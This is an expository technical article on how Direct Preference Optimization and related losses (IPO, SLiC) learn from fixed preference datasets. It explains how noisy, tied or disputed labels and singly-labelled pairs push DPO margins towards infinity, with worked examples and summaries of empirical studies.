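# Overfitting and collapse in offline preference optimisation with noisy or ambiguous preference pairs

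## How direct preference methods learn from a fixed dataset

Offline preference optimisation trains a language model on recorded comparisons. In each comparison, a person or another model has judged two responses to the same prompt and marked one as better. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO. Developers apply DPO late in training to make a model that already writes fluently more helpful or better at reasoning.

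In some pairs the worse response is labelled as better, and many pairs have no clear winner, but the DPO loss treats every label as equally good evidence, so a model can fit the errors. The model can also assign less probability to the responses labelled as better, produce narrow or repetitive output, or get worse as training continues. All of these failures stem from the form of the loss and the fixed dataset.

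### Fine-tuning, pairs and the reference model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is usually very small, so researchers work with its natural logarithm. For example, a response of fifty tokens might have a log-probability of −40.

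Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before preference training. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the probability of each response, token by token. This gives the model examples to imitate but none to avoid, and good demonstrations are expensive to write. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect, and this is much of the practical reason for using preference data. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one recorded as preferred (y_w, for "winner") and the other as rejected (y_l, for "loser").

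Preference training usually starts from the SFT model and keeps a frozen copy of it, the reference model π_ref, to measure how far the trained model π has moved. The standard measure is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π / π_ref) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model produces responses that the reference model would rarely produce.

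Turning comparisons into something a model can fit takes one further assumption. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. This is a strong assumption because it places all responses on a single scale. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that maximising a reward assumes a total order over responses, which circular preferences do not have.

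### From reward maximisation to a loss on pairs

DPO borrows its objective from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The aim is to find the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over responses drawn from π. The first term favours high-reward responses and the second charges for distance from the reference model, at a price β. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. A learned reward is accurate only in the neighbourhood of the responses behind it, and a model free to chase reward may lose its diversity and settle on a single high-scoring answer.

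This problem has an exact solution. The KL divergence is itself an average of log(π / π_ref) over responses from π, so dividing the whole objective by −β leaves an equivalent quantity to minimise, the average of

log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β.

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into the log of π divided by the product π_ref · exp(r/β). That product does not sum to one over all responses, but dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it a proper probability distribution. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between π and this new distribution, minus log Z(x). The choice of π has no effect on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best model is therefore

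π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In words, the optimum takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the response's reward. The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every response the model could give, which is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

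r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term now depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains of the reward is β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), the implicit reward, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin:

m = β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).

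Under Bradley-Terry, σ(m) is the probability of the preference that the dataset records. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood means minimising the average over all pairs of

−log σ(m),

and this is the DPO loss. It contains no separate reward model, and computing it requires nothing but the log-probabilities of the recorded responses under two models.

Dropping Z(x) loses nothing in principle, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal model. However, the match with RLHF is only guaranteed at the optimum, which a finite training run may not reach. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the match holds even when real preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry, as long as the reward-fitting loss has a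 minimum at finite rewards, which it may not have when the dataset is small.

### One pair, worked through

Take a single pair with β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, and invented log-probabilities:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −42 | −38 |
| Log-probability, trained model | −40 | −41 |
| Log-ratio (trained minus reference) | +2 | −3 |
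| Implicit reward (β × log-ratio) | +0.2 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. This gives the recorded preference a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.62 and the pair a loss of −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of log 2, about 0.69.

A margin of 0.5 already corresponds to a large change in relative probability. The reference model gave the rejected response about 55 times the probability of the preferred one, while the trained model gives the preferred response 2.7 times the probability of the rejected one. The odds have changed by a factor of e⁵, or nearly 150. The margin depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so m would also be 0.5 if the log-probability of the preferred response had fallen from −42 to −45 and that of the rejected one from −38 to −46.

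How hard training pushes on a pair follows from the gradient. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the frozen reference model contributes nothing, so the gradient for one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)].

Each training step moves against this gradient, raising the log-probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and is 0.38 in the example above. At m = 3 it is 0.05, while at m = −3, where the model strongly favours the opposite of the recorded order, it is 0.95. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs on which the model and the label disagree.

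Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters. When they trained a model without it, only raising the log-probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones, the model's output degenerated. One summary of a Reddit post repeated the word "when" dozens of times. But the weight depends only on m, so a flipped label, which names the worse response as the preferred one, gets the same heavy weight when it contradicts the model as a correct label gets when the model is wrong.

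The constant β scales the gradient and determines how far the model must move to reach a given margin. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the log-probabilities in the table give a margin of 2.5, a loss of 0.08 and a weight of 0.08. The loss is now close to zero, although the model is the same distance from the reference model as it was at the lower β. Reaching m = 3 requires a gap of 30 between the log-ratios at β = 0.1 and a gap of 6 at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore tends to keep the model closer to its starting point, which is consistent with its original role as the coefficient on the KL divergence penalty.

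No single value of β is correct in general. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026) ran DPO over a dense grid of settings at several model sizes. Results depended strongly on β and the learning rate, and good settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. The settings that minimised loss on held-out pairs correlated only weakly with those that did best on benchmarks, so held-out loss was a poor guide for choosing settings.

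### Other losses on the same margin

The logistic loss is one of several losses that can be applied to the margin m. Tang and colleagues treat each pair as a binary classification problem, in which the sign of m is the model's prediction of the winner. The natural loss would count wrong signs, but a count has no useful gradient, so methods replace it with a function f(m) that is easier to minimise. The main methods use one of three functions. DPO uses the logistic loss. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues designed to keep margins bounded, uses a squared loss. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss from support vector machines. The last three columns of the table below give the pull on the margin, −f′(m), at three points; for DPO this is the weight σ(−m).

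| Method | Loss f(m) | Pull at m = 0 | Pull at m = 0.5 | Pull at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | −log σ(m) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| IPO (squared) | (m − ½)² | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared loss given here matches Azar and colleagues' derivation up to a constant factor; Tang and colleagues write it with 1 in place of ½. SLiC, which uses the hinge loss, originally did not divide by the reference model's probabilities, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits a later refinement with adding that step. The original version also included a supervised term, which the general form omits.

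At m = 0, where training begins, minimising any of the three losses increases the margin. Tang and colleagues require this of every loss in the family, since a loss without this property would not favour the recorded winner. The losses differ at larger margins. The hinge loss stops pushing the margin up once m reaches 1, and the squared loss pushes it towards its target from either side, but the logistic loss keeps pushing it up slightly at every finite value.

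The usual test of what a model has learned ignores the size of the margin. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) counts a model as right about a new pair whenever the margin is positive. Margins of 0.01 and 30 therefore count equally, though the second implies a far greater departure from the reference model.

### What "offline" means

RLHF can start from the same preference pairs as DPO. Developers first train a separate reward model on the pairs, using the same logistic loss on reward differences. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. Generation and scoring continue throughout training, so the reward model scores the language model's current output, including responses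 that no rater saw.

DPO evaluates the log-probabilities of the responses in the dataset and never samples from the model. Tang and colleagues use "offline" in this sense, meaning that the data do not come from interaction with the model during training. This saves considerable computation because training needs no generation and no reward model. The reference model's log-probabilities also never change, so *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computes them once for all pairs before the first update and then stops using the reference model.

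The drawback is that the loss does not directly evaluate responses that appear in no pair. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to whatever the model currently produces. DPO's loss is derived from an objective with that penalty, but it measures departures from the reference model only at the recorded responses. Tang and colleagues show that the resulting restraint generally differs from the KL divergence in the original objective.

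Offline datasets also differ in where their responses come from. Responses are on-policy if they are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise. In Rafailov and colleagues' original method, both responses in a pair come from the reference model, so the data are on-policy at the first update and become less so as the model changes. They expected practitioners to reuse public datasets instead. If the model that generated such a dataset is unavailable, they suggest fine-tuning a substitute reference model on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data but does not remove it.

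### Offline training in current pipelines

The Allen Institute for AI trains its Olmo 3 models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the DPO data for the reasoning models without asking anyone to compare responses. For each of 200,000 prompts, they took the preferred response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model answered better. Further SFT on the larger model's responses had made Olmo worse, but the same responses were useful for DPO when paired with weaker ones.

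Ettinger and colleagues used about 260,000 prompts for the chat models. They combined pairs built with the same size-based rule with pairs in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of models, and added some multi-turn conversations. The gains from DPO were large but uneven. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judging model compares responses with a baseline's, the 7-billion-parameter chat model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.8% after SFT to 43.3% after DPO. Its score on the mathematics benchmark MATH rose from 65.1 to 79.6, but its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench fell from 20.0 to 18.8. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score rose by five points on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and fell by two on MATH.

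These numbers come from a variant of the loss in which Ettinger and colleagues divide each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens, so values of β from such runs are not directly comparable with the usual 0.1. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, for instance, sets β to 5 when it applies the length-normalised loss to an Olmo 2 model. This multiplies the summed log-ratio by 0.1 for a 50-token response and by 0.01 for a 500-token response.

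*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a later project that trained a mixture-of-experts model on the same Olmo 3 reasoning pairs. Such a model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The first run converged but left the model less accurate on benchmarks than its SFT checkpoint, although the same recipe had caused no such loss in a conventional dense model. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance load between the sub-networks, DPO improved response quality while preserving reasoning. DPO is also available for closed models. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini through a DPO service that OpenAI offers customers.

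## Wrong labels, near-ties and real disagreement

Researchers use "noise" to describe four different situations in preference data. The simplest is a random slip, in which a rater can see which response is better but marks the other by accident, with the same chance on every pair. Other errors depend on the pair. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) identifies length and confident wording as superficial cues that distort labels, so a padded wrong answer may repeatedly beat a short correct one. In a near-tie, the two responses are about equally good or equally bad, and a rater who has to choose does so more or less by chance. Stable disagreement arises when raters want different things. For example, one rater may consistently prefer a short answer and another a thorough one.

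Slips and biased judgements produce flipped labels. Near-ties and stable disagreement produce ambiguous pairs, where no label would be simply right or wrong.

### One label, four explanations

Suppose a dataset records response A as preferred to response B for some prompt. The table gives four invented situations that could have produced this record. The third column gives the margin m at which σ(m) equals the share of raters who would choose A.

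| Situation | Raters who would choose A | Matching margin | Suitable training action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is clearly better | 95% | +2.9 | Raise the margin |
| B is clearly better and the rater slipped | 5% | −2.9 | Reverse the label or drop the pair |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0 | Keep the margin near zero |
| Stable 60–40 split | 60% | +0.4 | Aim for a small margin, or treat the two groups differently |

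DPO starts by raising the margin equally hard in all four cases, which is right in the first row, backwards in the second and unjustified in the third. In the fourth row the direction matches the majority, but the label contains no information that would make training stop at 0.4.

If the four situations were equally common, 45% of labels favouring A would come from the clear win, 29% from the split, 24% from the coin toss and 2% from the slip. A single label is therefore weak evidence of a clear win, even when outright mistakes are rare.

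Collecting more labels for each pair helps only up to a point. Ten raters would easily separate a clear win from a mistaken label. But if raters choose at random, A still gets six or more votes out of ten 38% of the time, so a near-tie often looks like real disagreement. Even a thousand labels could not distinguish two groups with fixed, opposite tastes from one population whose members waver but slightly favour A. Doing so requires asking the same raters twice or recording who gave which label.

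Cho and colleagues' training method estimates whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied, and then reinforces, reverses or neutralises its label. It has no separate state for stable disagreement, where the right action depends on whether the developer wants an answer that suits the majority, a clarifying question, or different answers for different users.

### Formal models of label noise

Im and Li define two kinds of noisy dataset. An ε-mislabelled dataset starts from a noise-free one, in which every label names the better response, and swaps each label with probability ε. An ω-uncertain dataset instead draws each label at random from the true reward r*, so that the better response y_w wins with probability

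σ((r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l)) / ω).

A larger ω brings every label closer to a guess. The two models distribute errors very differently, as the chance of recording the worse response as preferred shows:

| Gap in true reward | ε = 0.2 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 45% | 48% |
| 1 | 20% | 27% | 38% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% | 18% |

Under the ε model, a rater is as likely to get an obvious comparison wrong as a close one, whereas under the ω model errors occur mostly in near-ties.

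At ω = 1 the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which DPO already assumes. The minority labels in such a dataset are useful because maximum likelihood estimation uses them to infer that a gap is small. If a cleaning procedure removed all of them, a pair that raters split 60–40 would look like a unanimous win.

Simulations suggest how large this ordinary variation could be. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used a reward model trained on human preferences as the ground truth and drew labels from the same formula. They needed ω = 0.9 to make 20% of labels disagree with the ground truth on Reddit summaries, and ω = 1.06 to make 30% disagree on dialogues from Anthropic. If their reward scores are treated as Bradley-Terry rewards, a rater who behaved exactly as DPO assumes would therefore "mislabel" about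 21% of the summary pairs and 29% of the dialogue pairs. These rates are high partly because both responses in each pair came from the same model and were often close in quality.

Gao and colleagues also simulated labels from an imperfect reward model by adding normally distributed errors to the true scores, which again mislabels mostly close pairs. At equal noise rates, uniform flips, Bradley-Terry-style sampling and these score errors all harmed the trained model to a similar degree, which suggests that the type of noise matters less than its amount. However, all three simulations assume one true reward and errors that favour no particular kind of response, so they leave out raters with different values and a bias towards long answers.

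A model in which the flip rate varies from pair to pair comes from Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*. Let p be the probability that a rater's genuine judgement favours the recorded winner, and let ε_x be the chance that something then flips the label of this particular pair. The probability of the recorded preference is

P = (1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p),

which rearranges to

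P − ½ = (1 − 2ε_x)(p − ½).

With a constant flip rate of 20%, a response's margin above 50% shrinks by two fifths. A response that 90% of raters prefer gets 74% of the labels and still comes out ahead. But if a misleading pair has a flip rate of 70%, the same response gets only 34%. Collecting more labels of the same kind would then make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Xu and colleagues estimate ε_x by logistic regression on response length, log-probability under the trained model, and implicit reward. For each property, they use the average over the two responses and the absolute difference. Swapping the responses leaves these features unchanged, so the regression can capture that raters make more errors when lengths differ greatly, but not that those errors favour the longer response. In their main tests, they also generated the flips with a logistic model on features of this kind.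 The tests therefore show that the method can recover this pattern of errors, but they do not establish that human raters follow it.

### What the published noise rates measure

A common claim is that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, cite seven studies for this range. One of the seven is by Gao and colleagues, and the other six are exactly the studies that Gao and colleagues summarise in a table of noise rates. The range thus comes from a single compilation, which combines three kinds of labeller:

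| Source of labels | Reported noise rates |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 19–37% on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions |
| AI judges | 15–34% on MT-Bench, 22% on Reddit summaries, 22–36% on Chatbot Arena, about 28–30% on Anthropic's dialogues, about 41% on Meta's data |
| Reward models | 21–27% on Reddit summaries, 26% on Stanford Human Preferences, 35% on WebGPT, 36–37% on Meta's data |

Gao and colleagues define noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts. Only the first row covers labels from people. The other two cover AI judges and reward models, which researchers normally test against human labels. Those rows therefore mostly show how often automated labellers disagree with human choices, some of which may be wrong.

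A second judge can disagree with 30% of the original labels for several reasons. If the second judge is always right, all of those labels are wrong. If both judges err independently and equally often, each has an error rate of only about 18%. If 60% of pairs are ties that each judge decides at random, and both judges are always right about the rest, they will disagree on 30% of pairs even though neither has made a mistake. Disagreement can also understate error, because two judges who share a bias towards long answers will agree on wrong labels.

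Im and Li cite two studies for the claim that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, are noisy. In one of them, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* by Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), three members of their laboratory relabelled 160 pairs, half from each part of the dataset. They could mark either response as better, both as good or both as bad, and the majority decided. The majority reversed the original label in 25% of pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%. With only 160 pairs, sampling error alone gives a range of about 18% to 32% for the reversal rate.

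The relabelling is also a second opinion, from a small group of experts who did not fully agree. Their Fleiss's κ was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of the low-agreement cases to simple mislabelling. They attributed 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions. These shares cover only the pairs on which the relabellers disagreed, so they cannot be used to estimate how many of the reversed labels were mistakes.

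In one mislabelled conversation about dating, the user liked the idea of board games and asked for other recommendations. The preferred response offered to invent a custom game, while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. In another conversation, a user asked whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both responses went along with the plan. The original raters had no "both are bad" option, so they had to choose one of these responses as the winner.

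### How often raters disagree, and why

Datasets with several labels per pair show disagreement more directly. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs labelled by a pool of 227 raters. Each pair has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers. Raters could also declare a tie, and *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of individual labels were ties after overlong responses were removed. To imitate typical data collection, its experiments sample one of the four labels for each training pair and ignore ties. DPO usually receives its data in this form, with one label per pair and no record of disagreement.

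In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used each rater's labels to count pairs on which raters chose opposite winners, leaving out pairs where every rater had at most a slight preference. By this measure, preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who clearly preferred it. The original HelpSteer2 release excluded samples with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues restored them before counting.

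They then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the causes, allowing several per pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

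The percentages are rough because they come from samples of at most 150 pairs per dataset and depend on a fair amount of judgement. Still, taste and unclear prompts clearly account for more of the disagreement than errors do. This counts against Xu and colleagues' assumption that all raters share one underlying preference and that outside influences such as distraction or tampering corrupt some labels. It also complicates the idea of length bias, because a rater who chooses the longer answer may have been misled by padding or may want more detail, and the label is the same in both cases.

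Standard training methods largely fail to capture these distinctions. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the majority label for each MultiPref pair. The models gave their favoured response an average 79% chance of winning when raters agreed on a winner, and 66% when most raters had declared a tie. For Skywork, a large public reward model, the figures were 84% and 76%. Reward models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs with diverging preferences as on pairs with broad agreement, even when trained on every individual label.

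### AI judges and pairs built from scores

Many preference datasets now contain no human comparisons. UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used, has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from various models. GPT-4 scored the responses, and the "binarized" version keeps two per prompt, selected based on those scores. The DPO loss uses only the order of the two, so a half-point lead and a five-point lead produce the same label.

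Preference pairs often have close scores. To get cleaner data for their experiments, Xu and colleagues removed UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less. This removed nearly a third of the training pairs, leaving 42,400 of 61,100. Many of the removed labels may be correct, but a slightly different score could have reversed them.

AI judges are also inconsistent on close pairs. Yeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4, asked repeatedly to choose between two subtly different responses, picked each about half the time. A dataset builder who asks only once records one of those answers as a definite preference. Asking several times reveals this inconsistency but does not remove systematic bias. Judges can favour a response because of its position in the prompt or because they wrote it, and a judge with such a bias will repeat the error across thousands of pairs.

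Some pairs are labelled without a judge, such as the Olmo 3 pairs built by model size, where the larger model's response is labelled as preferred. This rule is probably reliable on difficult prompts. On easy ones, both models may answer correctly, and the label then reflects which model wrote the response more than any difference in quality.

### Averaging over hidden groups of raters

When raters disagree for stable reasons, pooling their labels amounts to a vote, and a vote can produce a bad answer even if every label is sincere. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the labels but is not an input to the model. Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about other things than the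 Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which slightly benefits the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit of value from other content and nothing from grant information, while the remaining 20% gain 10 units from grant information and nothing from other content. Grant information is worth 2 units on average and other content only 0.8. But other content wins 80% of comparisons, because a comparison records which response a rater prefers and not how much more they gain from it.

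Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses, Bradley-Terry learning ranks each response a by its Borda count,

BC(a) = average over all responses b of P(a beats b),

and this ranking can differ from the ranking by average value. The score of a response also depends on which alternatives are in the set, so adding or removing other responses can change the order of two that have not changed themselves. DPO fits the same likelihood through its implicit reward, so the result applies to it under the same conditions. Real offline datasets are much sparser. If a prompt has one pair and one label, the direction of training on that pair depends on whichever rater happened to judge it, and majority opinion can emerge only as the model generalises across similar pairs.

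Hidden context can come from differences in instructions as well as differences between people. In one part of HH-RLHF, raters chose the more helpful response, and in the other they chose the less harmful one. For a dangerous request, raters could prefer a detailed answer under the first instruction and a refusal under the second. Both labels would be correct, but they would conflict in the combined training data because the model's input doesn't include the instruction.

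Siththaranjan et al. and Zhang et al. both train reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide spread can signal disagreement. In Zhang et al.'s tests, this improved the separation of diverging pairs from agreed ones by 0.16 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Standard DPO's implicit reward is a single number for each response, so a margin near zero could mean either that everyone is indifferent or that two groups hold strong and opposite views.

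## Why a single label can drive the margin without limit

Most preference pairs are labelled only once, so the observed preference rate for the chosen response is 100%. Under the DPO loss, the best fit to that rate is an infinite margin. Azar and colleagues made this argument when they introduced IPO as a bounded alternative. The argument is sound for an idealised model trained to convergence, but it is less clear how far it applies to a real language model.

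### From a certain preference to zero probability

Suppose every rater prefers response y to response y′. Bradley-Terry sets the probability of this preference, which is 1, equal to σ(r(y) − r(y′)). The sigmoid approaches 1 but never reaches it at a finite value, so the reward gap has to be infinite. The best model under the KL-penalised objective multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), which gives the two responses the ratio

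π(y′) / π(y) = π_ref(y′) / π_ref(y) · exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)) / β).

An infinite gap divided by any finite β is still infinite, so the exponential is zero. The best model never produces y′, even if the reference model produced it 99% of the time and β is 1,000.

The penalty loses its grip gradually as preferences approach certainty. If a share p of raters prefers y, the reward gap is log(p / (1 − p)), and the odds of y over y′ change by a factor of (p / (1 − p)) to the power 1/β:

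| Raters who prefer y | Reward gap | Change in odds, β = 1 | Change in odds, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | ×1 | ×1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | ×4 | ×1.15 |
| 99% | 4.60 | ×99 | ×1.58 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | ×9,999 | ×2.51 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Dropping a response that everyone dislikes may do no harm, but small samples make uncertain preferences look certain. If 80% of raters prefer y, three independent labels all favour y with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all favour y′ with probability 0.008, so just over half of such pairs look unanimous. With one label per pair, all of them do. Fitting each label exactly then requires an infinite margin, in the right direction for four fifths of the pairs and in the wrong direction for the rest, although the correct margin is 1.39 for every pair.

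Margins can also grow without limit across a whole dataset. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) show in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that minimising the DPO loss sends the margin of every pair to infinity for any positive β, if no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. A larger β slows this growth, but the margins still go to infinity. *GaugeVLM* (2026), a paper on spatial supervision for vision-language models, adds that binary preference labels do not determine how large the margins should be, because the loss does not include the strength of each preference.

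The argument holds only if the labels are compatible. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, no set of rewards satisfies all three labels, and DPO's margins settle at zero. But a dataset with one pair per prompt, like binarized UltraFeedback, cannot contain such a contradiction within a prompt.

Under plain gradient descent, a freely moving margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the weight σ(−m) shrinks roughly as e^(−m). But each further unit of margin is still a large change in the model. Going from m = 5 to m = 6 lowers the loss on a pair from 0.007 to 0.002, while at β = 0.1 it multiplies the model's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

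### Why a separate reward model holds RLHF back

RLHF fits the same logistic loss to the same labels, so a reward model that fitted them perfectly would also have infinite reward gaps. Azar and colleagues argue that real reward models avoid this because developers regularise them, which keeps the rewards finite and underfitted to the labels. The second stage then trains the language model against these fixed rewards, and the KL penalty works as intended. If the reward gap on a pair is 3, the best model multiplies the odds by e^(3/β), which is about 20 at β = 1 and 1.35 at β = 10, however long the second stage runs.

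DPO merges the two stages. Its implicit reward is a function of the language model's own probabilities, so fitting a label more closely also moves the model further from the reference. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit this movement in DPO too. But DPO's result on unanimous pairs then depends on when training stops, whereas RLHF has a finite end point to converge on. This could plausibly explain why RLHF might be more robust, but Azar and colleagues did not test it, because their experiments compare DPO only with IPO. Fisch and colleagues apply the same idea by training the language model to match a separate reward model's scores.

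### Deriving a loss that stops at one half

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which the objective values preferences. They write a general objective,

E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the model being trained, y′ comes from μ, the distribution that produced the dataset's responses, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Choosing Ψ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) gives the same optimal model as RLHF and DPO when Bradley-Terry holds. On this scale, raising a win probability from 99% to 99.6% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 73%, and a certain win has infinite value.

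IPO uses Ψ(p) = p instead. A response's reward is then its average chance of beating a response drawn from μ, written P(y beats μ), which cannot exceed 1. Putting this reward into the formula for the best model gives, for any two responses,

m = P(y beats μ) − P(y′ beats μ).

Suppose two responses, y and y′, are equally common in μ, and every rater prefers y. When y is compared with a random response from μ, half the time that response is y itself, which counts as a 50% chance of winning, and half the time it is y′, which y always beats. The average win rate is therefore ¾ for y and ¼ for y′, a margin of ½. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, IPO's best model produces y with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. DPO's best model produces y with probability 100% at all three values of β.

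A dataset does not contain these average win probabilities, but Azar and colleagues prove that individual labels can stand in for them. Each record enters the loss twice. In the recorded order the margin is m and the target is 1, for a win. In the reverse order the margin is −m and the target is 0, for a loss. The average of the two squared errors is

½[(m − 1)² + (−m)²] = (m − ½)² + ¼.

Only the first term depends on the model, so IPO minimises the squared loss (m − ½)² given earlier, and the margin settles at ½.

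The proof assumes that both responses come independently from the same distribution. Pairs that match a strong model's response with a weak model's, as in the Olmo 3 data, break this assumption. The loss still stops at ½ on such pairs, but it no longer corresponds exactly to the objective behind it.

If a pair has several labels, both losses find a compromise between them. For a share q of labels favouring y, the best margin for that pair alone is log(q / (1 − q)) under DPO and q − ½ under IPO:

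| Labels favouring y | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 0.50 |
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 0.50 |

IPO therefore limits the damage a single misleading label can do, but it does not detect such labels. A flipped label still moves the margin to ½ in the wrong direction.

### The bandit experiments

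Azar and colleagues tested the two losses on bandit problems, which have no prompts and only a few responses. Their model had one adjustable number per response, which a softmax converted into probabilities, and started from a uniform reference. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, drawing nine pairs at random for each step, and repeated every setting with ten random seeds.

The main experiment used three responses and one label for each possible pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO drove the probability of a to 1 at every regularisation strength. IPO gave all three responses substantial probability when regularisation was strong. Its exact solution for this dataset has margins of ⅓ between a and b, ⅓ between b and c, and ⅔ between a and c. At β = 1 this gives the three responses probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%, and at β = 0.1 it gives 96%, 3% and 0.1%. IPO can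 therefore also produce a nearly deterministic policy, but β controls how close to deterministic it gets.

Tang and colleagues reran this problem with a wider range of losses. The logistic loss and others that still slope downward at large margins kept raising the probability of a, while the squared and hinge losses limited the increase. This supports the view that the persistent slope drives the margin up without limit, and that DPO is only one example of a loss with this property.

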